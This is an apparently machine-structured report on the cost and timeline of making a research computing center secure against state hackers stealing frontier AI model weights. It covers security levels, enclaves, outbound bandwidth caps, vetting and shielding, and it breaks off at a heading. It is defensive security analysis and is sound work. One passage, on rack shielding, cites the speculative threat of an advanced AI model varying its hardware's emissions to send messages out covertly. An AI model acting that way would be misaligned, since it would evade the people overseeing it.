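# Cost and timeline of upgrading a research computing center to withstand state-level attackers

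## What a research computing center is, and what withstanding a state means

A research computing center is a university or national laboratory facility that runs large shared computers for many researchers, most of whom work elsewhere. Many of these computers now use the same processors that AI companies use, so a center can hold the weights of a frontier AI model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Protecting them from a foreign intelligence service is much harder than storing them. Centers developed around open access, while governments protect their own secrets with special buildings, vetted staff and inspected equipment. Moving a center from open access to that kind of protection takes money and years, and the amounts depend on how strong an attacker the center has to stop.

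### An ordinary center

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol in England, is a well-documented example. The British government funded it and the university runs it. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes 5,448 Nvidia GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, drawing under 5 megawatts inside prefabricated modules in a car park. The first module was running about two weeks after it was delivered to an empty concrete pad, and the team planned to have the whole system working within a year of signing the contract. Facilities built to government secrecy rules all take longer.

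*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a research supercomputer into four zones: access, computing, storage and management. A researcher connects over the internet to a login node in the access zone, usually through SSH, a protocol for encrypted remote commands. The researcher then submits a job to a queue, and scheduling software starts it on the compute nodes when enough of them are free. The job is the researcher's own code, which the staff have usually never read. Hundreds or thousands of people may hold accounts.

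Cloud companies separate their customers with virtual machines, which act as software walls. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) explains that Isambard-AI could not readily use them because its users need the full speed of the bare hardware. Strangers' code therefore runs on the system without those walls. Guo and Tomlinson warn of "breakout" on shared hardware, where a malicious user escapes an assigned compartment and reaches the host machine or another user's memory.

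The network is open by design too. In 2010 the US Energy Sciences Network introduced the Science DMZ, a small separate network whose data-transfer machines bypass the firewalls that would slow scientific traffic, according to *Benchmarking NetBASILISK* (2021). This helps scientists move large datasets from telescopes and particle detectors, but it would also help a thief move stolen data. At full speed, a 100-gigabit-per-second link carries a terabyte out of the building in about 80 seconds.

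Few people watch over all this. *Software and Computing for Small HEP Experiments* (2022) describes a "sea change" in the number and type of users at one example, the Department of Energy's NERSC center in California, with no change in the number of staff who support them. Bristol buys its round-the-clock threat monitoring from NCC Group, a commercial firm.

Research computing centers do take precautions against attack. At many national laboratories, users can get in only through SSH on the login nodes, usually behind a hardened relay machine and two-factor authentication, according to *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026). Bristol's firewall has a single opening to the internet, users' access certificates expire after a limited time, and outside staff can cut off any user in an emergency. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues include "sponsored hackers"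 among the threats the design should address. But the Bristol machine falls under only Official, the lowest of the three British government classification tiers.

### Why the weights would be there, and who would want them

One national laboratory has already hosted a closed frontier model. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network for researchers at three nuclear weapons laboratories. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), published in Vox, reports that an OpenAI representative had brought the weights that May in locked metal briefcases, under armed guard (quoted in van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). Venado has 2,560 GPU-equipped chips, fewer than half as many as Isambard-AI. A large university machine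 therefore has enough processors to run such a model, but it lacks the classified network and the guards.

Universities have a different reason to want the weights. Some research requires them, such as interpretability work, which examines the computations inside a model, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. A company may be unwilling to send copies to twenty academic groups but willing to place one copy at a center those groups already use. A center also sells no competing model, so several developers, or a government evaluator, might accept it as a neutral host. Isambard-AI has to support the work of Britain's AI Safety Institute alongside ordinary academic research. The idea of a neutral host is still mostly theoretical, though, and Los Alamos is a weapons laboratory rather than an open center.

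Stealing a model's weights saves a government the cost of training the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, the thief needs only computers and the model's basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights. The motive for theft also grows as models become more capable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest level of protection, is concerned with a model that can automate AI research. Rival states would want either to possess such a model or to deny it to others.

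The size of frontier weights, which run to terabytes, gives the defender one advantage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. To steal them, an attacker has to transfer a very large file or carry out a disk.

### Five security levels, and the gap at the top

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, reprints the full description of the attackers' resources.

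| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget for one operation, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, the organization's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, one year | $10 million |
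| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion |

"State-level attacker" covers the last two rows. The SL5 attacker has ten times the people and a hundred times the money of the other, plus expertise years ahead of anything public. In both rows, the specialists include spies and burglars as well as hackers, and can draw on state resources such as intercepted communications. The budgets somewhat understate the threat, since a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for.

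SL4-type operations are also more common than SL5-type ones. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a center with valuable weights should expect to be the target of one. There are only a handful of SL5-type operations, and a center faces one only if a government ranks its weights among its highest priorities. That ranking depends more on the model than on the center, and it can change after the building is finished.

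The center has to buy different protections at each level. At SL4, the weights sit in isolated storage, hardware limits how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of security protect them. Outside connections are still possible through specialized equipment. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except in production use, everyone who enters is supervised, the center accepts hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources, and there are eight layers of security. The SL5 benchmark also includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence. A research computing center exists to let outsiders log in, so the step from SL4 to SL5 is probably the more disruptive one.

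Even at this price, protection is not guaranteed. RAND defines an SL4 system as one that can "likely thwart" most operations at its level, and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 operation. A budget for "SL5 security" therefore pays for a list of measures that informed people consider reasonable but whose effectiveness is untested.

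In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed an SL5 design that builders could start on now with proven technologies. The design covers only running finished models, in a purpose-built facility with fixed software, little connectivity and restricted entry. It would help a center that lets researchers query a model, but would help much less where researchers want to run their own code, which is most of what a research center is for.

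### Terms from government security

Much of the vocabulary comes from the world of classified information, and each term stands for something a center would have to pay for.

A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility) is a room or building that the US government has approved for its most closely held intelligence. It can be one small office or an entire computer hall. An intelligence directive, ICD 705, and its technical standards set the rules for walls, doors, alarms, locks and soundproofing. A facility that meets these rules still needs accreditation, a formal government decision that it may hold classified material. Privately held weights are not normally classified, so the draft SL5 standard uses the SCIF rules but makes the organization's own security chief the accrediting authority.

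TEMPEST is protection against spying through the signals that equipment gives off. Processors, cables and power lines leak electromagnetic and other signals as they work, and an attacker with a good enough receiver can sometimes use them to recover secrets such as encryption keys. The usual defenses are metal shielding and filtered power. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that data center standards rarely recommend adequate TEMPEST controls outside classified settings, so an ordinary center has probably never budgeted for them. It is less clear how much these controls are worth, because RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how feasible such attacks are.

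A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the outside world. Data must be carried in or out on physical media, as when o3 was carried in briefcases. Air gaps make theft slower and riskier but do not rule it out, and RAND's catalog of attack methods includes digital access to air-gapped networks. A weight enclave is the most isolated part of a secure network and holds only the machines that handle the weights directly.

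A security clearance is a government decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Employers cannot issue one. Cleared people can still betray their employer or be pressured, so the two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present or give approval before anyone takes a sensitive action. That rule alone can double the staff needed for a night shift.

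### What a price has to include

The cost of an upgrade falls under five headings:

- The building: walls, shielding, entry controls, alarms, and power and cooling that fit inside a secure perimeter.
- Staff: guards, security engineers and cleared administrators, along with the time and money that vetting them takes.
- Hardware assurance: processors with the right protective features, and supply-chain assurance, meaning checks that nobody tampered with equipment or software before it arrived.
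- Continuous monitoring: people and software watching the systems day and night for signs of intrusion.
- Red-teaming: authorized attacks on the center itself, by specialists good enough to imitate a state.

The building and most of the hardware assurance are one-off costs, though replacement hardware needs new checks. Staff, monitoring and red-teaming are yearly costs. Ordinary centers already have both kinds. Isambard-AI, for example, cost over £200 million for equipment, modules and plant, and over £300 million including five to six years of running costs. That implies running costs of roughly £17 million to £20 million a year, mostly for electricity and then for the support team. A security program with a small construction bill and a large payroll can become more expensive within a few years than one with the opposite pattern, so the one-off cost alone is a poor guide to the total.

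The full price of a secure facility is also different from the added cost of security, which is what the facility costs beyond an ordinary one of the same size and power. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* counts servers, networking, the building and utility works as capital costs, and a center pays for all of these regardless of the threat it faces. As a hypothetical example, if a shielded hall costs $60 million and an equivalent unshielded hall costs $45 million, the added cost of security is $15 million. But a center that already owns the unshielded hall and cannot convert it must still pay the full $60 million, less the value of any use it can make of the old hall. IAPS similarly says that building security into a data center from the start is simpler and cheaper than retrofitting it, and that some features cannot be added later.

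None of the five headings covers the loss of access for existing users. When Los Alamos moved Venado to its classified network, the machine was no longer available for open science and was used instead for work such as studying aging plutonium. Los Alamos had always intended the move and planned another machine for basic research. A university with a single large computer would have to close part of it to most of its users or buy a second.

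No published source appears to price the upgrade of an existing center as a whole. The nearest figure is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, where Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, puts new, full-scale, government-owned SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. Those would be national installations for frontier developers, many times the size of a 5-megawatt university machine, and Nevo gives no breakdown for scaling the figure down. The same essay proposes a government study of which existing facilities could be retrofitted. In NIST's draft, Guo and Tomlinson leave the largest items (the building, the staff and the supply chain) to separate work. An estimate for one center therefore has to start from the parts that have prices, such as secure rooms, classified computer halls, clearances and compliance programs.

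## The draft SL5 standard: what would have to be built

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026, lists many of those parts. It gives no prices, but it describes the network, rooms, chips and staff of an SL5 site in enough detail for a center to start asking for quotes.

### Who wrote it, and what they left for later

The six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit. The task force's technical side has about 100 members from AI companies, government and data center firms. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), but the draft notes that the people listed do not necessarily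 agree with the whole text. None of the 19 names is listed with a university or national laboratory. The draft is designed for a different kind of user, mainly an AI company whose own models are close to doing its research for it.

The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls. It covers 43 controls, chosen because they require construction, hardware purchases or organizational skills that take years to put in place. A complete SL5 standard will also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, chiefly Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's rules for cloud systems that hold Secret data, so the draft covers only part of what a center would have to buy.

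The text is also likely to change, since the web edition, updated on June 4, 2026, is still version 0.1 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard*). NIST's agenda for a July workshop (2026) lists a talk by Thiergart on the overlay and one by co-author Luis Cosio on AI705, a companion that adapts the SCIF rules in ICD 705 to AI work areas and signal leaks.

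### One network inside another

The design starts from an air-gapped network called the SL5 Network. It includes the workstations of everyone who trains, studies or runs the protected model, and one or more weight enclaves, where all training, inference (running the finished model), fine-tuning and interpretability work on that model takes place. Less sensitive models and experiments that need no weights stay outside the enclaves, in the wider network. Programs there can query the protected model, but only through a narrow connection.

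Each enclave has to fit in one facility. An organization may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly, and anything too large for the narrow connection has to travel on encrypted disks. That could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft suggests carrying disks between sites once a day to keep the copies of the model synchronized, but calls this idea speculative. These limits would matter little to a single research center, whose machine is already in one place, but a lot to two centers that wanted to pool their machines.

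The wider SL5 Network may cover several buildings or cities if every site meets the same physical rules. Each link between sites needs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each end needs its own pair to encrypt and decrypt, so even the simplest link takes four devices. The devices must be certified to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic equipment. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure perimeter must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. A center that kept its machines and its researchers' desks inside one perimeter would not need the encryption devices or the conduit.

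Incoming data lands in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems, where software checks it for material meant to corrupt or hijack an AI model, and people review what the software flags. The rule covers datasets, code, images and configuration files. An AI company with a fairly steady set of suppliers might manage this, but a research center receives files from hundreds of unrelated projects. It would need permanent reviewers, and files would probably have to queue.

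### The cap on outgoing data

The narrow connection around the enclave relies more on the nature of AI models than any other part of the design does. Hardware at the boundary limits how many bits can leave each second. Because model weights are far larger than written answers, one limit can let the answers through and still make theft very slow. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The cap works even if nobody notices the intruder, as long as the intruder cannot tamper with the limiter or walk out with a disk.

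Thiergart and colleagues leave each operator to choose the rate based on the size of the model and the expected attacker. For example, a model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each has 2 terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to move them is that number of bits divided by the rate. The last column assumes that a token of text takes about 32 bits.

| Outbound rate | Time to move 2 terabytes | Text the channel can carry |
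|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second (a fast research link) | 160 seconds | 3 billion tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 31 million tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 31,000 tokens per second |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.1 years | 3,100 tokens per second |

If one person reading an answer needs 50 tokens per second, the 1-megabit channel can serve about 600 people at once and the 100-kilobit channel about 60. Either channel would be enough for a center whose users only ask the model questions.

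Half a year is still too short a delay on its own, since an SL5 attacker can spend several years on one operation. But to finish in 185 days, a thief would have to fill the whole channel day and night, and users would notice that their answers had stopped. A thief who used only a tenth of the channel to stay hidden would need five years, by which time the model would probably have lost most of its value. The center therefore still depends on somebody noticing the theft if the limit is 1 megabit per second, but hardly does at 100 kilobits per second, where even a thief using the whole channel would need five years.

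A thief can compress the weights before sending them, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) explains, so the operator has to leave a margin when setting caps. But text generally compresses much better than weights do, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes using this difference to set tighter caps without hurting legitimate users.

Anthropic already runs a weaker version of the SL5 draft's limit on outbound data. In May 2025, *Activating ASL3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold the company's model weights. Those controls target criminals and other non-state attackers, and they work partly by detecting and blocking unusual traffic, whereas the draft calls for a fixed limit in hardware. Anthropic found that it had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems. A research center would have to do the same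 before choosing a rate, and its many separate projects would make the job bigger. The limiting device is probably one of the cheaper items in the draft, and the study of data flows may well cost more than the device.

The cap is less practical for research than for conversation. Interpretability researchers collect activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. If a model produces 10,000 of these numbers per token at one layer, at two bytes each, a million tokens yield 20 gigabytes. Transferring that much data takes 44 hours at 1 megabit per second and 18 days at 100 kilobits per second. A 10-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter is also 20 gigabytes, so a cap at these rates gives small models little protection. The proposal acknowledges that the method assumes weights far larger than the outputs, and that operators need other controls when they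 are not.

The draft would have researchers with large outputs analyze them inside the enclave and send out only a summary, so their code would run where the software rules are strictest.

### Only signed code, and no notebooks

Machines in an enclave may run only software on an approved list. Each program must pass testing and receive a cryptographic signature, and the AI processors themselves must check that signature before running the program. Current chips lack some of the features this requires. The draft also bans interactive coding environments inside enclaves.

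This is the sharpest conflict with ordinary research. A lot of interpretability work happens in a notebook, a program in which the researcher runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and then decides what to run next. A researcher might try thirty variations this way in an afternoon. If testing and signing each variation took a working day, all thirty would take six weeks. A center could reduce the delay by getting a general analysis tool approved once and letting researchers change only its settings, but then they could ask only the questions its designers had foreseen.

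Even with signatures, an attacker could leak data by chaining together several approved operations that are each harmless alone. The draft standard suggests two remedies: processors that enforce an approved order of operations, or a restricted set of operations that someone has checked both individually and in combination. Either would further limit researchers' freedom. The draft lists as an open question whether such methods are feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability, which are most of what academics would want the weights for.

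The rules are looser outside the enclave, where code that nobody has fully reviewed may run in confined environments with few privileges. This rule is meant mainly for experiments that AI models write and run themselves, but a visiting researcher's code would fit the same arrangement. A center could therefore let outsiders run their own programs on open models and let those programs send questions to the protected one. Because there is no external connection, researchers could not log in from home over SSH. They would have to come to a terminal inside the secure zone, and someone would have to carry their results out by hand.

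### Who may enter

The draft's personnel rules sort every job into one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for basic corporate access to SenL-5 for people with custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview candidates and their references. Staff go through screening again every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

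The obligations grow with the level:

- SenL-1 and SenL-2: a confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring.
- SenL-3: reporting of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs.
- SenL-4: notice of travel, and acceptance that sensitive actions need a second person's approval.
- SenL-5: special custody procedures, and restrictions that continue after the job ends.

Much of this would be awkward on a campus, where foreign co-authors, conference travel and outside consulting are normal parts of the work.

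The rule on entering secure zones affects the payroll more than any other. Anyone without SenL-5 status, including SenL-4 staff and vendors' repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout, and the center must log what the escorted person does. Two authorized people must be present at all times. All terminals on the SL5 Network are inside secure zones, so a doctoral student who wants to ask the model one question needs either the highest level of vetting or an escort from the small SenL-5 staff.

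Keeping two people on duty at every hour of the week takes 336 hours of work, or 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours each. Allowing for holidays and sickness, a center would have to hire a minimum of about ten SenL-5 staff to keep one zone open around the clock, not counting escorts for visitors. Closing at night would reduce that number, but machines also fail at night. The draft also requires a standing insider-threat team that draws on information security, personnel, legal and physical security staff, and it requires two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, to approve any operation on the weights.

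### Walls, racks and doors

The draft calls its secure zones Red Zones and bases them on the rules for SCIFs. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous, soundproofed barrier. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Ducts, power lines and fire-suppression pipes must pass through the barrier without weakening it. The zone also needs radio shielding and its own power conditioning. The draft prohibits wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so all equipment inside must use wired connections.

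Each entrance needs a vestibule with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping through behind the first. Alarms must cover every entry point and the space inside. Under the SCIF rules, guards have 15 minutes to respond if the secret material is in approved safes and 5 minutes if it is in the open. A running supercomputer can't be kept in a safe, so a machine hall would presumably fall under the 5-minute rule. A campus police force across town might not arrive in time, so the center might have to pay for guards on site.

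Racks that process the protected model need a second layer of shielding, which must weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The draft SL5 standard cites two threats: spies could intercept the signals, and an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its equipment's emissions to send messages. The second threat is speculative, and a center that only hosts another organization's finished model might reasonably rank it low.

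A center may not need all of the SCIF rules. The draft SL5 standard says an operator should apply a subset, depending on whether it fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage, research espionage and AI systems acting on their own. The draft does not specify which rules an operator concerned only with theft could skip. Soundproofing may be one, since a trillion weights are too many to leak through conversation.

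The draft cites the 2010 version of ICD 705 and technical specifications from 2020, but the Office of the Director of National Intelligence updated the directive in 2025. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes the update as the largest change to SCIF standards in 15 years, with significant new measures against radio and electromagnetic threats. A hall built to the versions cited in the draft could therefore have shielding that is already out of date. Designing to the 2025 rules is safer, though the shielding will probably cost more.

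### What an existing hall could keep

Thiergart and colleagues write that the long-lead items as a group "cannot be retrofitted on short notice when the need becomes urgent", but they do not assess each item separately. The verdicts below are inferences from the requirements and assume an ordinary hall with a working machine in it.

| Item | Could an existing hall take it? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
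| Cutting all outside connections | Yes, quickly | Remote users lose access |
| Separate enclave network with an outbound cap | Yes | New cabling, and a study of all data flows |
| Staging area for incoming data | Yes | Separate equipment and permanent reviewers |
| Paired encryptors and alarmed conduit | Yes | Digging between buildings; unnecessary on one site |
| Vestibules and alarms | Usually | Floor space at each door, guards within reach |
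| Continuous walls, floor and ceiling | Sometimes | Building work around a live machine |
| Shielding for the whole zone | Rarely | Treating every pipe, duct and cable that crosses the barrier |
| Shielded racks | Only by replacing or enclosing the racks | Cooling and power must still reach the machines |
| Processors with the required security features | No | Manufacturers must design the features in |
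| Signed code only | Partly | Software can go on a list now; the processors' own checks need new chips |
| Sensitivity levels and the two-person rule | Yes, slowly | Hiring and vetting |

On this reading, the claim holds for shielding and processors but is too broad for the network. A center could cut its outside connections in a day and install a bandwidth cap within months. To add shielding, many centers would realistically have to either remove the machine, line the room and put the machine back, or build a new room. Isambard-AI's prefabricated modules might make it easier to add a new shielded hall beside the old one, but they would not be easy to line from the inside.

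The task force's dates depend on this difference between what takes months and what takes years. It wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* puts the switch at three to six months. Both figures assume that the slow work is already done. A center with a shielded hall, suitable processors and vetted staff could probably disconnect its network, load the weights and start enforcing the rules in six months, but a center without them would still be at the design stage. A center that starts in early 2027 has three years to finish the slow work if the option is to exist by the end of 2029.

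Even the companies the standard is meant for are far from meeting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from December 2026 that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's risk report from August describes state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws as outside the scope of its current safeguards. Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile on the website of MATS, a research training program. Until one of these is built and survives a serious attack by testers, 2028 is a target rather than a forecast, and a research center would be adopting a design that nobody has yet run.

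### Questions that could change the bill

Several of the questions that the draft SL5 standard leaves open directly affect cost. It does not settle whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building, which may be the most expensive open question for a university. A center could enclose part of its existing hall and leave the rest to ordinary users if separate racks are enough, but the hall would be of little use if the enclave needs its own building. The draft does allow unprotected areas in the same facility, provided that no network path connects them to the protected side. It also leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding, and how far secure zones must have separate power, cooling and fire suppression.

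Some of the defenses may not work. Nobody can reliably detect hostile content in incoming data when a skilled attacker has designed it to pass inspection. The draft requires screening anyway, along with spending on research, and says that the field needs breakthroughs. It also expresses doubt that any long-distance link can resist the strongest states, even with several encryptors in a row, which is another reason for a center to keep everything on one site.

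The draft SL5 standard also leaves open whether accreditation by an organization's own security chief gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. A security chief whose university president faces a grant deadline would be under some pressure to approve the facility. An outside inspector would have less reason to overlook defects, though government approval doesn't guarantee security. According to IAPS, foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

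The draft SL5 standard gives most prominence to vetting. It describes its five vetting levels as the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of government clearances and concedes that they may not be enough. A private employer can use only the records that the law opens to it, and it cannot ask an intelligence agency whether a candidate's name has come up in an intercepted message. The two-person rule exists partly to make up for that weakness, but it fails if a state recruits both people, and an SL5 attacker has years to try. Closer monitoring is an alternative, but privacy law may limit it, and the draft mentions California and Illinois as difficult places. The draft also does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens to an equivalent standard.

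They suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal powers. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for a much larger government role, arguing that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that the existing clearance system is too slow for the AI industry, which employs a very high proportion of technical staff from abroad. She also said that the strict separation of information in government programs would reduce productivity too much. She preferred to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones where necessary.

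University research groups also recruit internationally, so her objection applies to them at least as strongly. A weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos already has cleared staff, and the government can investigate new hires. Unless a university that adopted the draft could persuade an agency to sponsor its staff for clearances, it would be relying on private vetting, which the draft treats as its least reliable control.

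## RAND's inference-only design and the proposal for a national SL5 facility

The draft SL5 standard tries to allow most of a frontier lab's work, with controls around it. RAND's August 2026 design, the "secure inference data center", instead protects weights by limiting the site to inference. Nevo's 2025 proposal is far larger, a national program whose last stage would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. Much of the difference in cost and time between the RAND and Nevo proposals comes from what each site would have to do.

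### A data center with most of its features removed

Steve Comer of RAND and the security consultant William Young planned a site of this kind before RAND published its design. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), they start with a generic AI data center and list the steps it performs. They then cut every step and feature the job doesn't need, and write rules for whatever controls the remaining ones. The resulting design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, few physical inputs and almost nobody on site, and its service can be slow or intermittent. They also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system, which is roughly the approach of the draft SL5 standard, has "limited upside".

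RAND's August design has similar limits and three main technical parts. One part is partitioning, which divides the site into compartments so that an intruder who takes over one does not automatically reach the others. In a simple version, one compartment would receive questions, another would hold the weights and compute answers, and a third would release the answers.

Data diodes let data pass between compartments in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and a light sensor at the other. The receiving end has nothing that could transmit, so no software flaw can reverse the flow. A site that answers questions needs at least one diode for incoming questions and another for outgoing answers. A thief can't pull weights out through the inbound diode or send commands in through the outbound one.

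An attacker could still hide malicious code in a question, take over the machine that reads it, and send out pieces of the weights disguised as answers. Diodes alone don't stop this, so the design also needs strict rules about which messages may cross between compartments, and some assurance that the equipment follows them.

The assurance comes from formal methods, which means proving mathematically that a component meets its written specification for every possible input. Testing can't do this, because a device that checks a 64-byte message has 2<sup>512</sup> possible inputs, and no test program could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Proofs get much harder as components grow, which is one reason to keep the features few and the software fixed. A proof also covers only what the specification describes, so it would not reveal that someone had altered a chip at the factory or bribed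 a guard.

RAND's design is meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms and the users' data, but it sacrifices availability by limiting connectivity. A commercial chatbot would hardly work that way, but researchers at a computing center already submit jobs to a queue and come back later. Fixed software is a bigger problem, because a model with a different internal structure may need new software and new proofs before the site can run it.

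### What a researcher could do there

The verdicts below are inferences from the limits that RAND and Comer and Young describe.

| Research task | Possible? | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Running a large set of test questions | Yes | Results arrive in batches |
| Conversation with the model | Sometimes | Service may be delayed or intermittent |
| Searching for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards | Slowly | Each attempt depends on the last answer |
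| Recording activations | Only if the designers built it in | Fixed software, large outputs |
| Comparing many versions of a model | Rarely | Each set of weights is a new physical input |
| Fine-tuning or training | No | The site runs finished models only |
| Running one's own code next to the weights | No | Fixed software |

The inference-only design works well for test questions. A hundred thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each total about 3.2 gigabits, which a 1-megabit-per-second channel carries in under an hour. The search for weaknesses also involves only text, but it suits the design poorly because it takes repeated rounds. If answers were released once a day, a search of 200 rounds would take about 200 days.

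Interpretability research is the main loss under the inference-only design. In its 2024 study, RAND expected some of this work to need direct access to the weights, and placed it on a completely isolated network along with training. RAND also noted that much of the existing interpretability and debugging software gives users the full weights, which breaks even the SL3 rules. A center that chose the inference-only design would therefore still need a separate isolated research area, or would have to turn away researchers who need the weights.

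### A design without a price

RAND's published summary of the design includes no figures for cost, staff or construction time. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A center can't order such a facility yet because the design is unfinished, and RAND advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping.

The narrow scope should lower some costs, because there would be no stream of outside code to test and sign and fewer researchers to escort. But custom equipment and mathematical proofs are expensive to produce the first time and cheap to copy. If the design work cost $50 million, for example, ten centers could split it for $5 million each. A single university would be unwise to go first unless a government or company paid for the design.

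The nearest staffing figure is in RAND's 2024 study, whose SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of capable state hackers. SL5 includes everything in SL4 and adds several armed guards at all times, frequent inspections of every device on the isolated network, and physical protection for staff who handle sensitive material. At an assumed $200,000 per person, a team of 100 costs $20 million a year, close to the entire running cost of Isambard-AI. RAND wrote those benchmarks for AI companies with large, busy networks. A small site with fixed software could probably manage with fewer people, though how many fewer will be a guess until someone runs one.

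### Nevo's three stages and the "tens of billions"

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published Nevo's proposal in a collection of project ideas for the government. It covers hardware, software, staff, buildings and joint security operations such as government red-team exercises. Its purpose is to give the United States the option of SL5. Agencies and companies would develop the tools now and decide later which models justify using them.

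The project would have three stages. The Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the government's AI standards center would first study feasibility, including construction requirements, legal powers and whether existing sites could be converted. The second stage would be small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them from scratch. They would be used to test equipment, train staff and do sensitive government work. They would also house models in emergencies, when a model turns out to be dangerous only after a company has trained it. The last stage would be full-scale facilities, which the government would own and run through partnerships like those at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

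RAND's 2026 design fits the pilot stage almost exactly, because it is for running finished models and RAND recommends it for the same kinds of users. The two proposals are therefore more like parts of one program than rivals. The pilot is the part closest in size to a research computing center, but Nevo gives no price for it.

The "tens of billions" figure covers only the full-scale stage. Nevo calls that stage a "massive undertaking" that would involve the military for physical security, intelligence agencies for counterintelligence, AI companies, chip manufacturers and specialized builders. The essay doesn't break down the figure or specify the number of sites, their power, or whether processors and running costs are included.

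Without those facts, the figure is a poor guide to the added cost of security. Isambard-AI cost more than £40 million per megawatt, excluding running costs. At that rate, a 500-megawatt AI data center with no special security would cost over £20 billion, so the computers could account for most of Nevo's sum. Scaling that sum down to 5 megawatts would give roughly the cost of Isambard-AI, and the cost of the walls, guards and shielding would still be uncertain.

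The feasibility study would be most useful to a university because it would examine conversions. Guo and Tomlinson's July 2026 draft for NIST is a smaller step by the government. It compares threats with existing protections and makes basic recommendations, but it doesn't assess particular buildings.

### Five years, three years or today

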